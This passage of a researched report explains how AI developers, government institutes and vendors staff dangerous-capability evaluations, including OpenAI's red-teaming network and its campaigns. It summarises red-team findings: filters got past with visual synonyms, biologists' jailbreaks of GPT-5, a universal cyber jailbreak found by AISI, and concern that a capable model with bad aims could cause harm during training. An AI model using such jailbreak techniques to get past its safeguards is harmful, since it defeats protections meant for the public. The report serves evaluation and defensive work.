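# Contracted domain experts in testing AI models for dangerous capabilities

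## Why does testing AI models for dangerous capabilities call for two kinds of expertise?

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm, typically making biological or chemical weapons or breaking into computer networks. The companies that build the most capable models run these tests before release and publish the results in a report called a system card. Government institutes also run them, as do third-party evaluators, which are organisations independent of the developer. Developers use the results to decide whether to release a model and what safeguards it needs.

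Evaluators test for dangerous capabilities indirectly, because testing for the harm itself would mean letting somebody build the weapon. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the usual method. The developer sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that would make severe harm possible, and then tests the model on proxy tasks that give evidence of how close it is to that level. In DeepMind's example, evaluators check whether the model helps an amateur pass a multiple-choice test about making a bioweapon. Interpreting the score requires a biologist to judge how much it indicates about what the amateur could do in a laboratory, and someone who knows machine learning to judge whether the model could have done better than it did on a first attempt.

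### The basic terms

Red teaming means probing a model as an adversary would, to find harmful abilities or weak safeguards. Red-teamers follow up whatever looks promising, whereas a benchmark gives every model the same fixed tasks and produces a score.

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of developers' published safety policies, reproduces one policy that lists the main techniques: prompt engineering (careful wording of the request), fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) and the use of tools. That developer's stated aims include overcoming refusals and avoiding underestimating what the model can do. Developers train their models to decline dangerous requests, so a model that declines a question about a toxin may still be able to answer it.

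Much elicitation consists of building a scaffold, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. A language model on its own returns text, but inside a scaffold it can run a program, read the error message and try again. The same model may therefore fail a task in one scaffold and complete it in another.

A model's score also means little without a human baseline, which is the score or time that people reach on the same tasks. *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals* (Cai, 2025) describes a test built by SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation where Bryce Cai works. The test gives a model a virology experiment that has gone wrong and asks which factors matter for fixing it. SecureBio also put the questions to virologists, each within their own narrow field, and found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024 and long since overtaken, matched the median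 virologist.

Uplift usually means a change in what people can do that results from access to AI, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). In safety work, the word generally refers to an increase, and the worry is that AI will increase what people with bad intentions can do. An uplift study measures uplift by comparing people who work with a model to people who work without one. Researchers who study human performance use the word for any measurable gain in performance or output from access to AI, without a particular risk in mind.

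### Five jobs in one evaluation

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, divides the development of a test into four jobs: generating a risk model and turning it into questions that a test can plausibly answer, compiling the question set, building the elicitation method and any scaffold, and setting the criteria for assessment. Running the test and interpreting the results is a fifth job.

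| Job | What somebody has to do | Skill it needs most |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling the threat | Work out who might cause the harm, which steps would stop them, and where a model could help | Domain |
| Writing tasks and answer keys | Turn those steps into questions or exercises and fix the answers that count as correct | Domain, with some machine learning |
| Eliciting the model's best performance | Prompt, equip and if necessary further train the model until it does its best | Machine learning |
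| Grading outputs | Decide whether an answer would work, including answers that merely look right | Domain |
| Judging the result against a risk threshold | Decide whether the score puts the model near the dangerous level | Both |

Thurnherr and colleagues describe a test of whether a language model would help a biology novice engineer a harmful pathogen. It can involve questions compiled from subject experts, classified data on existing engineered pathogens, prompting strategies, and attempts to get round the model's safeguards. A biologist with the right clearance can supply the questions and read the data, but the prompting and the attempts to get round the safeguards require someone who knows how language models behave. Thurnherr and colleagues point out that a simpler test, such as putting basic biology questions to a model, takes little technical skill.

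Domain experts can go wrong without noticing when they write test tasks. An expert who has never studied how models fail may write questions that any current model answers easily, or that a model can answer from the wording alone, and neither kind reveals much about whether a model is dangerous.

Outside experts can grade a model's answers, but grading alone gives an incomplete picture of the danger. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) describes how Google asked outside domain experts to judge whether its early Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. This method finds problematic answers, but graders may have gaps in their own knowledge, and biosecurity specialists disagree substantially about how much danger AI adds. Reading finished answers also doesn't show graders what a determined person would do with them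 over several weeks, which is what uplift studies measure.

Judging the result takes both domain and machine-learning expertise. DeepMind notes that capability thresholds can be abstract, so a domain expert has to describe what crossing one would look like in a laboratory or on a network. DeepMind also notes that nobody can run the tests constantly. Developers therefore leave a safety buffer between the score that triggers action and the threshold, measured in months or in "effective compute" (training computation, adjusted for better algorithms). Setting the buffer requires forecasting how much better the next model will be, which takes machine-learning expertise.

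A mistake in one job affects the jobs that follow. If the threat model leaves out the step where a model would help most, nobody writes a task for that step, and careful grading can't make up for the omission. Weak elicitation can hide an ability that the model has, so that whoever judges the result finds the low score reassuring. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) uses the example of vulnerability research, the search for software flaws that an attacker could exploit, and warns that a test that misses a critical level of this ability might lead to decisions with significant risk implications. Splitting the jobs among several people adds another difficulty because, as Thurnherr and colleagues observe, interpreting a result accurately can require extensive knowledge of how the test was developed.

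### How few people have both skills

Dual expertise means that one person or permanent team is expert in both machine learning and a hazardous domain, either biosecurity or offensive security (attacking computer systems). Nobody appears to have published a count of the people who have it. The available evidence is an argument, scattered job advertisements and statements from evaluators who cannot hire such people.

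*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that a good evaluator of frontier models needs domain expertise, judgement that is hard to write down as rules, familiarity with how AI systems fail, and skill in designing tests, and that few practitioners in any profession have all four. It attributes the shortage to how expertise develops rather than to temporary market conditions, which implies that higher pay alone would not end it. It also claims that ten thousand less expert evaluators cannot replace a hundred highly expert ones, because the larger group's questions cluster in the easy-to-medium range, where the strongest models all do well. The paper bases this claim on reasoning about a distribution and gives no head-count to support it. The claim still matters a good deal for hired experts, because hiring makes it easy to recruit widely.

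Employers' job advertisements are consistent with this argument but don't prove it. In an advertisement that closed in September 2026, AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, described its chemical and biological team as "unusually interdisciplinary". The team has machine-learning researchers, software engineers, virologists, bacteriologists and biosecurity experts, so different people supply the two kinds of expertise. AISI said in another recent advertisement that it was building a dedicated engineering capability for the team. In an advertisement from early 2025, when it was still called the AI Safety Institute, it offered research engineers coaching from a research scientist with a background in both machine learning and biology.

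The pattern is similar in cybersecurity. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI and data science, told applicants for an offensive-security post that deep machine-learning expertise was "welcome but not required". AISI tells applicants that substantial machine-learning experience helps in most technical roles, but that some of its most valuable hires know more about another domain, such as cybersecurity. In 2024 METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own, did the reverse and listed cybersecurity and subject-matter expertise among its "bonus attributes". Some employers ask for both. NIST, the US standards agency, wanted a year of specialised experience that included research on biological AI models and a demonstrated understanding of their biosecurity implications. This is not strong evidence, because an employer that asks for one skill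 may think the other is easy to teach, and an advertisement for both skills does not show how many people applied.

Staff numbers at evaluators are better evidence. METR had about 35 employees when its chief executive, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that it was short of talent rather than money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. Its postings at the time offered up to $503,000 a year, compared with a maximum of $365,000 for a research scientist in the 2024 advertisement, though the two figures may cover different roles. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, which supports Barnes's remark about money. Most of the people METR wants are machine-learning researchers, so its shortage is of one skill. People who also know virology or network intrusion must be a smaller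 group.

Other evaluators describe the same shortage. Cai called SecureBio "one of the few organizations" working where biology and AI evaluation meet. In May 2026 Barnes wrote that METR and its peers felt "woefully under-resourced" and were struggling to run all the assessments that companies and governments asked of them. The blogger Haggstrom reproduced the passage in *The situation we are in*. Evaluators have an interest in saying that more evaluators are needed, so unfilled posts at an organisation that has the money to hire are stronger evidence of a shortage than these statements.

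Governments face the same problem with less to spend. LawAI's *Building AI surge capacity* (2025), a think-tank report on how the US government could call in technical experts during an AI crisis, argues that keeping hundreds of specialists on private-sector pay would cost too much and would probably breach federal pay ceilings. It adds that the people with the most current knowledge work at the technological frontier, mostly outside government. It therefore recommends calling on outside experts as threats arise. AI developers and evaluators use similar reasoning when they need a virologist for only two weeks.

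Organizations that test AI models hire domain experts in three main ways. A developer can keep its own red-teaming network, a list of outside specialists it hires for short-term work. It can buy from an expert-data vendor, a company that recruits specialists and sells their questions, gradings and test sessions. Or a developer, government institute or third-party evaluator can contract an individual or specialist firm directly, for one job with a fixed scope, period and fee. Thurnherr and colleagues consider a form of direct contracting in which a government institute develops tests jointly with outside specialists. This brings in rare knowledge while the institute keeps its access to classified information, but it requires extra coordination.

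### Shorter test windows

Qualified evaluators are scarce, and they now also have less time. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) compares current practice with the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week. Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks, evaluators can try basic prompting, run public benchmarks and catch obvious problems, but usually cannot design new tests, adapt old ones, build a scaffold for the particular model or re-run what failed.

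A short testing window affects some of the five jobs more than others. Biologists can model a threat and write questions months before a model arrives, but elicitation often has to start afresh with each model, and grading can't begin until the model has produced answers. A short window therefore constrains the machine-learning work most, and a hired grader is of little use unless the contract is already signed on the day access opens. Longer windows have drawbacks too. They take up the developer's staff time and may delay a release, and a model can change so much in 20 business days that the version evaluators tested differs from the one the public gets.

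By July 2026, testers were reporting tighter limits on their work. Axios, in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, reported that some evaluators were getting far less time before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers often shared a single connection to the model, with a usage cap, and quickly ran out of queries. That hurts elicitation most, because good elicitation relies on many attempts. Larger tests also needed increasing amounts of computing power, which was making them prohibitively expensive to build. Axios gave no count of how many testers had lost time, so its report is better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said the short windows and limited access arise because companies grant access voluntarily, so evaluators have to stay on good terms with them.

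Domain knowledge has also become more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To build it responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where the Russian and North Korean governments push up prices. One AI company dismissed the concern and told him that its model could simply find new flaws on the open internet.

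Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of the third-party evaluator Apollo Research, thinks a check just before launch comes too late, because a capable model with bad aims could do damage during training or internal testing. Some evaluators want outside testing to take place during training, which would require them to have biologists and security specialists on call for months.

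## How does a developer's own red-teaming network work, and what does its breadth find?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published the recruitment terms for its red-teaming network and an account of how it runs the testing. Some of the testers' findings appear in its system cards.

### From one-off hires to a standing network

OpenAI has brought in outside experts to test its major models since early 2022, starting with the image generator DALL-E 2, according to its *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024). For the language model GPT-4, released in March 2023, it hired 50 academics and other professionals, who probed the model over six months. Murgia interviewed more than a dozen of them for the Financial Times article *OpenAI's red team* (2023). Each tester spent 10 to 40 hours on the model, and most of the interviewees earned about $100 an hour. The testing therefore took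 between 500 and 2,000 hours in total, and the fees came to between $50,000 and $200,000 if OpenAI paid everyone at that rate.

The testers included lawyers, teachers, risk analysts and security researchers as well as academics, and most of them lived in the US or Europe. Murgia names 14 of them, including an English instructor at a community college who tested for learning loss, a Nairobi lawyer who was the only African on the team, and at least five people who did research on AI. The only chemist among them, Andrew White, connected the model to outside tools. None of the 14 was a biologist, though the other 36 testers may have included some.

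In September 2023 OpenAI replaced this kind of hiring with a standing arrangement, the OpenAI Red Teaming Network. In its open call, OpenAI said it wanted a community of trusted experts to consult at various stages of a model's development, instead of selecting people before each major release. It listed 26 fields of interest, including biology, chemistry and cybersecurity but also anthropology, child safety, finance, law and linguistics.

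Members of OpenAI's red-teaming network could commit as little as 5 to 10 hours a year, with the time agreed individually. OpenAI would pay them for their time on projects, usually under a non-disclosure agreement. Members would not test every model, because OpenAI would choose people to fit each project and bring new perspectives into later ones. Applicants needed demonstrated expertise in a relevant field and no conflicts of interest. OpenAI favoured people from under-represented groups and many countries, and people who spoke more than one language. Applicants did not need experience with AI systems, and OpenAI marked technical ability "not required".

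These criteria make sense for a company that wants to know how its product will treat many kinds of people. They are less suited to dangerous-capability evaluations, because a virologist with five hours a year and no technical background could grade answers but do little elicitation.

Applications closed on December 1, 2023. OpenAI wrote at the time that it might reopen them "in the near future", but it later removed that sentence, and the page still shows applications as closed. OpenAI didn't say in its call for applications how many members it wanted. The head-counts in its later system cards cover outside testers in general, so they don't show the size of the network either.

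### The steps of a campaign

OpenAI calls a scoped effort to test a model, system or problem a "campaign". *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) divides a campaign into four steps: choosing the testers, choosing the version of the model they get, giving them an interface and instructions, and turning their findings into tests. Because this is OpenAI's own description, it is a better guide to what the company intends than to how closely each campaign follows the plan.

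**Choosing the testers.** OpenAI decides whom to invite based on the risks it gives priority to for each model. Staff begin with a threat model, then write questions for each area of testing. For the natural sciences, Ahmad and colleagues suggest asking what the model can currently do, and where that changes the risk by making dangerous work faster, more accurate, cheaper or less dependent on expertise. For GPT-4, OpenAI gave priority to natural science, cybersecurity, and the model's ability to act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, a later image generator, it focused more on misleading images and bias.

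OpenAI's staff choose the initial areas to test, because they have seen the early test results and know how the company built the model. The outside experts can then narrow or widen the list, but if nobody on the staff thinks of a danger, OpenAI won't recruit specialists in it, and the campaign will catch it only if a tester hired for another reason happens to notice. Staff can also leave an area to existing benchmarks if those are good enough, which leaves more expert hours for areas where nobody yet knows what a good benchmark would measure.

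Developers usually add safeguards in stages, so they have to choose which version of a model red-teamers will test. Post-training, the later phase of training, teaches a model to follow instructions and decline some requests. Developers then add system-level safeguards, such as filters and monitoring software, to the finished model. Ahmad and colleagues compare four kinds of access that differ in how many of these safeguards are in place.

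| Version that testers get | What it can reveal | Main drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, without safeguards | Early signs of new abilities, in time to influence post-training | The model is harder to use and less helpful, so it may not show all it can do; running it takes extra engineering |
| Before release, with some safeguards | Whether refusals hold, and what abilities post-training adds | Its safety behaviour differs from that of the released product |
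| Before release, with safeguards in and around the model | How well some of the system-level safeguards work | Policy enforcement and the detection of misuse may be missing |
| After release | How the whole product behaves, including its tools and enforcement | Users already have the model when the findings arrive |

Refusals can hide what a model knows, which is a reason to run dangerous-capability evaluations on the version without safeguards. But a model that hasn't been through post-training is often bad at following instructions, and a tester may mistake this for ignorance. Results from an early version can also be out of date by release. Ahmad and colleagues add that thorough elicitation might require deeper access than any of the four kinds provides.

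For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI got around this problem in its own capability tests by using, where relevant, a "helpful-only" version post-trained to answer instead of refusing. But the outside biologists it hired to attempt misuse worked with a prototype of the monitoring system switched on, so their results reflect how well the safeguards held more than the model's knowledge.

The version of a model that testers work on can change during a campaign, as it did with GPT-4o, which can hold spoken conversations. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), more than 100 outside testers, who came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them, worked on the model between early March and late June 2024. In the first phase, 10 people tried early versions, one exchange at a time. The second phase had 30 testers, working on versions with early safeguards, and the third had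 65, working on more advanced versions that could also produce images. In the fourth phase, 65 testers held live conversations with near-final versions through the iPhone app. These figures add up to 170, so some people probably took part in more than one phase.

OpenAI has given testers three kinds of interface, according to Ahmad and colleagues. An API lets a tester's own software send requests to the model, so one person can try many variations. The consumer product shows what an ordinary user would see. A feedback platform can show several of the model's answers side by side, with set questions about them. OpenAI didn't require members of its network to know how to program, and an API is of little use to those who can't, so the choice of interface affects which flaws a tester can find.

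Testers' instructions normally cover what the model can do, what safeguards it has, which risks matter most and how to record results. When OpenAI is looking for unknown risks, it leaves testers largely free to explore. When it already has a threat in mind, it may specify the areas to test, the threat models and the format of the findings in advance. Open exploration relies more on the tester's imagination, and its results are harder to compare.

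Testers then document each finding, usually in a set format. A record contains the request and the model's answer, or the whole conversation, with the type of problem, a severity rating and the reasoning behind the rating. Testers include the reasoning because someone else later decides what to do about the finding. Ahmad and colleagues expect records to need more detail as models hold longer conversations and use other software.

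After a red-teaming campaign, OpenAI's staff check whether an existing policy covers the behaviour in each example and, if so, whether the model broke it. If no policy applies, they write one or change how they want the model to behave. OpenAI decides what is acceptable if testers and staff disagree.

The best examples then become seeds for automated tests. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this for DALL-E 3. Testers who were free to explore had found gaps in the handling of misleading images, sexual content and self-harm, and OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more requests like theirs. In DALL-E 3, a language model rewrites each request before the image generator receives it. OpenAI used a GPT-4 classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to check whether the rewriting model had refused or adequately rewritten each forbidden request. Staff could then rerun the test on later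 versions without hiring anyone.

OpenAI has reused the work of biologists in the same way. Experienced testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety tried to get a model to give out weapons-related information or actionable dual-use information, which has both peaceful and harmful uses. OpenAI turned their requests into a fixed test set and reported that, on this set, the reasoning version of GPT-5 responded acceptably 92.1% of the time, compared with 82.9% for its predecessor, o3. The test covers only the approaches the experts thought of at the time, so a better score shows that the newer model handles those approaches better, but not how it would respond to new ones.

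### What breadth found

The best-known finding from the GPT-4o campaign is that, on rare occasions, the model began to speak in a voice like the user's. Nobody had set out to look for this. In one recording, it shouted "No!" and carried on in a voice similar to the tester's. The fault raises a risk of fraud and impersonation. OpenAI responded by restricting the model to preset voices and adding a classifier that stops the audio when the voice strays from them. In the company's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and between 4% and 5% of its alarms were false.

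Finding this fault took many conversations with many different speakers, which a large and varied group provides, but no special skill. OpenAI later reused some of the group's recordings to check how reliably its safeguards worked across a range of voices.

Testers of OpenAI's image generators got past the company's defences against sexually explicit images by using visual synonyms, which are requests for something that looks like the forbidden content without naming it. Ahmad and colleagues report that OpenAI strengthened the defences before deploying the system. Filters often fail this way because the people who write them can't think of every way to describe something, and a larger group will think of more.

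Some findings depended on what a tester knew about a language or a place. Roya Pakzad, a technology and human-rights researcher, questioned GPT-4 in English and Farsi. Murgia reports that the model invented a higher proportion of names, numbers and events in Farsi. Boru Gollo, the Nairobi lawyer, noticed that the model sometimes gave prejudiced answers about particular groups.

The GPT-4 exercise also produced findings closer to severe harm. Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, examined how the model might help with a cyberattack on military systems, and told Murgia that she had not expected such detailed guidance. She and other security testers found that its answers became considerably safer over the testing period. Her account establishes that the model gave detailed answers, but it would have taken a different kind of test to show whether an attack based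 on them would have worked.

Testers also found that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in formats such as Base64, a standard way of writing data as ordinary characters. Ahmad and colleagues say this led OpenAI to build further evaluations, in which one model encrypts or compresses a passage and another tries to recover it.

OpenAI chose which findings to publish, and Murgia's interviewees chose what to tell a newspaper, so these examples are not a fair sample of everything the testers saw. Still, a capable person with the right language, background or curiosity could have made most of the published findings in a few hours.

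### When more testers help

A little arithmetic shows why a large group is good at finding this sort of flaw. Suppose each tester has a 2% chance of coming across it, and the testers work independently. A single tester misses it with probability 0.98. Fifty testers all miss it with probability 0.98^50, about 36%, so the group finds it with probability

1 − 0.98^50 ≈ 64%.

A hundred testers would find it 87% of the time, and 400 would almost certainly find it.

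The calculation assumes that every tester has some chance of finding the flaw. If finding it takes a skill that none of them has, each tester's chance is zero, and adding more testers without that skill does not help.

Most real cases are somewhere in between. Suppose one specialist in a hundred has the necessary skill and would find the flaw half the time. Someone picked at random then has a 0.5% chance of finding it, and 50 people picked at random have a 22% chance between them. One person known to have the skill has a 50% chance. Developers often don't know which skill to look for when they test a new kind of product, such as a model that talks, so a broad group is a sensible choice. For biological weapons or network intrusion, they usually have a threat model that specifies the harm, so they can recruit people with the relevant skill directly.

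Testers aren't fully independent either. They share instructions, an interface and a model version, so everyone using the chat window will miss a flaw that appears only when software sends thousands of requests. Some campaigns also encourage collaboration. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave 19 biologists a shared Slack channel, where they discussed their work and built on one another's discoveries. This probably helped them develop promising approaches further, but it also means that the number of reports overstates the number of separate lines of attack.

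### How many experts, and for how long

OpenAI's outside teams have grown a great deal since GPT-4.

| Testing | Outside testers | Time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022 | 50 | 10 to 40 hours each |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | More than 100 | Four phases, March to June |
| GPT-5, 2025, all campaigns | More than 400 | More than 5,000 hours in total |
| GPT-5, biologists using the API | 19 | About 380 hours over 10 days |

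The total for GPT-5 equals about two and a half years of full-time work, but only about 12 or 13 hours per tester, near the bottom of the range for GPT-4. The biologists worked about 20 hours each. OpenAI has expanded its testing much more by adding people than by asking each person to test in more depth.

In a separate GPT-5 campaign, OpenAI recruited 25 people with backgrounds in defence, intelligence and law enforcement to judge whether the model would help someone plan a violent attack. The testers saw answers from GPT-5 and o3 side by side, without knowing which model wrote which, and rated which was safer. They chose GPT-5 65% of the time, with a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points. In a similar comparison on biological weapons, testers who held or were studying for doctorates chose GPT-5 60% of the time, with a margin of about 7 points. Hiding the models' identities removes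 some of the bias that comes from knowing which model is new. However, the comparison measures only which model seems safer, not whether either is too dangerous.

The 19 biologists had the harder task of finding jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and testing how much useful information an attacker could extract in a short time. They reported 46 potential jailbreaks, roughly one for every eight hours of work. Most of the reports included some prohibited content, but OpenAI judged that only three, or about one for every 127 hours of work, contained information practically useful for developing a bioweapon. OpenAI added that its monitoring software would have blocked all three.

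Government testers got further than the biologists with the same model. The safeguards team at Britain's AISI found several jailbreaks that got past GPT-5's own refusals, one of which evaded every layer of protection. OpenAI said it was patching that one, and that in practice creating it would have triggered enough warnings to get the account banned. The two groups' results aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI had given AISI prototypes of the safeguards and unpublished information about how the monitoring worked.

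AISI had a similar result in 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that AISI's testers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI then changed the safeguards, but a configuration error prevented AISI from verifying the final version. Six hours is about what OpenAI asks of the least active members of its network in a year. The result suggests that who does the testing, and what they know about the system, can matter more than the total hours.

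The GPT-5.5 card also covers campaigns by outside testers. Experts who kept trying to jailbreak the model on biological topics could get it to fail, but the surrounding safeguards identified the relevant high-priority jailbreaks. OpenAI reports that the final version of those safeguards blocked every verified high-severity jailbreak from its biological and cyber campaigns. Advisers on OpenAI's Cyber Frontier Risk Council pointed out where the cyber safeguards might get in the way of legitimate defenders. They recommended keeping much authorised vulnerability research available, such as research on software the user owns, and reserving some advanced work for verified defenders. Nearly 200 early-access partners also gave feedback, but it came from real uses of the model rather than attempts to attack it.

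OpenAI sometimes recruits many experts in one field instead of a few in each of several. In October 2025, it worked with more than 170 mental health experts on an update to how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The company credits the work with cutting the share of responses that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. These experts brought a range of clinical judgement to one subject, where practitioners can reasonably disagree about the best reply.

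### What a network costs

Fees are the smaller part of the cost. If 200 members each give 10 hours a year, the network provides 2,000 hours, about what one full-time employee works in a year, but from many more people. At $100 an hour, which most of Murgia's interviewees earned, those hours cost $200,000, well under the $365,000 that was the most METR offered for a research scientist in 2024.

The network provides little depth in any one field. Spread evenly over the 26 fields in OpenAI's open call, 2,000 hours a year come to about 77 hours of biology, or two working weeks, shared among seven or eight people. Each of them has to read the instructions and learn the interface. If that takes two hours, it uses a fifth of the network's time before testing starts. One employee working the same 2,000 hours would do this only once, and could spend months building a scaffold or following up a single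 worrying result.

The developer's own staff also have to write the threat models and instructions, prepare the model versions, build the interfaces and check the findings, many of which turn out to be minor. When two outside groups spent two weeks looking for ways to hijack ChatGPT through its connections to other services, they reported 47 findings, of which OpenAI counted 10 as notable. Ahmad and colleagues call this form of red teaming resource intensive and doubt that organisations with less money could use it at scale.

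Testers have to think like attackers and read harmful material, which can cause psychological harm. Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health support, fair pay and informed consent. Testers also get to use new models early, which could give an unfair advantage to the many who have research or business interests of their own.

Software is taking over some of the work that a large group used to do. In 2024 OpenAI observed that automated red teaming, in which AI models generate the attacks, could produce many examples but tended to repeat known strategies or invent ones that didn't work. Its researchers tried to fix this by training an attacking model with rewards for succeeding and for differing from its earlier attempts. Microsoft's red team has combined human and automated testing. More than 70 of its own specialists tested GPT-5 by hand while its software ran almost a million adversarial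 conversations, according to OpenAI.

By September 2026 automated attackers had become a large part of OpenAI's published testing. The company used them to write a fixed set of adversarial requests on biology, violence and cybersecurity for GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model at release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), half of the requests came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the model's training, to test whether the model's resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks. The company also continued its external testing and checked that jailbreaks from earlier rounds no longer worked. On its set of cyber jailbreak tests, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Such comparisons can make the newer model look better than it is. OpenAI explains in the system card that earlier models are expected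 to score lower on the fixed set because the attackers wrote those requests to defeat earlier models.

Human testers now need to know more than they did in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues predicted in 2024 that as models reasoned better, people would need more knowledge to judge how risky an answer was and would have to work harder to get past the safeguards. OpenAI's choice of biologists for GPT-5 fits that prediction. Half of the 19 had substantial experience attacking its earlier models through the API, and OpenAI picked the other half for their computational biology backgrounds. The 2023 open call had required neither qualification.

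## What do companies that supply experts for hire provide?

A developer that can't find the right experts in its own network can buy their time from an expert-data vendor. Most of what these vendors sell is used to train models. They play a smaller part in dangerous-capability evaluation, and there is much less public evidence about that work.

Vendors' work is in demand because developers now train models by letting them attempt a task many times and rewarding the good attempts. This works well for software, because a computer can check whether a program runs, but nobody has an automatic check for a legal memo or an advertisement. Developers have therefore paid professionals billions of dollars to write detailed criteria for good work in their fields, according to *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a long report on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. Dangerous-capability evaluations also need experts who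 can write down what a good answer contains, so a company that supplies such experts for training can easily supply them for testing.

### How the companies recruit

Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 as a recruitment platform that used AI interviews to match engineers abroad with technology companies. AI developers kept asking it for professionals to produce training data, and it changed its business to supply them. Handshake ran a job-search network for students and already had verified records of graduates and PhDs when developers began paying for experts in maths, law and science, according to *Handshake Reinvents as Expert Data Provider*, a note by the investment research firm Sacra.

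Scale AI and Surge AI manage large projects from start to finish. Sacra's *Mercor versus Scale and Surge* describes how they recruit and vet workers, assign tasks through software and track the quality of the results. There is very little public evidence about Turing. In *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, Buteau describes Turing as using its pool of technical workers to sell training services, and adds that there is less first-hand evidence about Surge than about some of its rivals.

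Mercor's vetting is the best documented. Applicants create a profile, then sit a 20-minute video interview with an AI voice agent, according to Contrary Research. The agent asked one applicant, a writer whom 凤凰网 calls Katya, specific questions about her CV. Mercor then required a contract, a background check and monitoring software on her computer. The company claims to accept 1% to 2% of applicants, according to bianet's *Humans in the machine*, which also found people with doctorates who could see no pattern in who got work. A low acceptance rate shows that many people apply, but not that the interview picks the right ones. A 20-minute interview may establish that someone is a biologist, but it's unlikely to show whether she can write a question that reveals what a model can do.

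### What the experts earn and what clients pay

Advertised pay varies widely by profession. The rates below come from the Swedish business newspaper Dagens PS (*Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*), the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (*الراتب 1000 دولار في الساعة.. لماذا يخشى أصحاب هذه الوظائف من المستقبل؟*), and the blogger gadallon (*Is Mercor the Future of the (White Collar) Gig Economy?*).

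| Specialist | Company | Advertised hourly rate | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partners in venture capital firms | Surge AI | Up to $1,000 | Al Bayan |
| Management consultants and investment bankers | Surge AI | $300 to $500 | Al Bayan |
| Physicians | Mercor | $110 to $250 | Dagens PS |
| Chemists with advanced degrees | Alignerr, part of Labelbox | Up to $200 | Al Bayan |
| Lawyers | Mercor | $60 to $150 | Dagens PS |
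| Biology PhDs with laboratory experience | Mercor | $60 to $80 | gadallon |

Biologists with laboratory experience, whom biological testing needs most, are at the bottom of the table. Their listing is older than most of the others and dates from when Mercor paid its contractors $1.5 million a day. Mercor now claims to pay more than $4 million a day, so the rate may have risen. Advertisements also show the most a company might pay. Mercor has put its average at between $105 and $125 an hour, about what OpenAI paid most of the GPT-4 testers whom Murgia interviewed.

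These companies mostly keep what they charge clients secret. Mercor's competitor Second Talent reports that Mercor quotes a price only after a call. In 2024, when Mercor was still largely a recruitment business, it charged a monthly subscription and 30% of each full-time hire's salary, according to Sacra's *LinkedIn for data labelers*.

Mercor's own claims allow a rough estimate of how clients' payments are split between the company and its experts. Mercor says it pays experts $4 million a day, which would total $1.46 billion over a full year, and that its gross revenue passed an annual rate of $2 billion in June 2026. Experts would then receive about 73% of what clients pay, or about 52% if Mercor pays that much only on working days. A client would therefore pay between $137 and $192 for an hour that earns the expert $100. The estimate is rough because both of Mercor's figures are minimums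 and may not refer to the same month.

### From a request to delivered data

Katya's first project shows how Mercor turns a customer's request into data. The company added her to a Slack channel where several hundred people were writing questions that users might ask a chatbot. For each question, they wrote an ideal answer and a detailed list of the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took several hours, and other workers then reviewed the result. Managers referred to the buyer only as "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model she was training or why.

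The project stopped two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced the client's work was over. Mercor offered her a different job rating chatbot conversations, and the induction call took place 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Another contractor, whom bianet calls Victoria, worked through an unnamed broker on a project for a leading AI developer. The developer cut the time allowed for each task, workers received no pay for tasks that ran over, and the project's workforce tripled.

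Neither woman was testing for dangerous capabilities, so their accounts are only indirect evidence about such testing. Still, a biologist working under the same conditions would not know which model she was examining or what threat the developer had in mind, and she couldn't tell the client if the test missed the important step. A two-day project would also leave her no time to learn how the model fails.

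Training and testing also require different questions. According to Dagens PS, Mercor's experts write clinical cases, legal questions and maths problems hard enough to make a model answer wrongly, then correct its answer. This is a sensible way to find out what to train a model on, but a test made up only of questions that one model got wrong would make that model look weaker than it is. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the model would then seem safer than it is.

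### What the companies sell, and what developers use to test for danger

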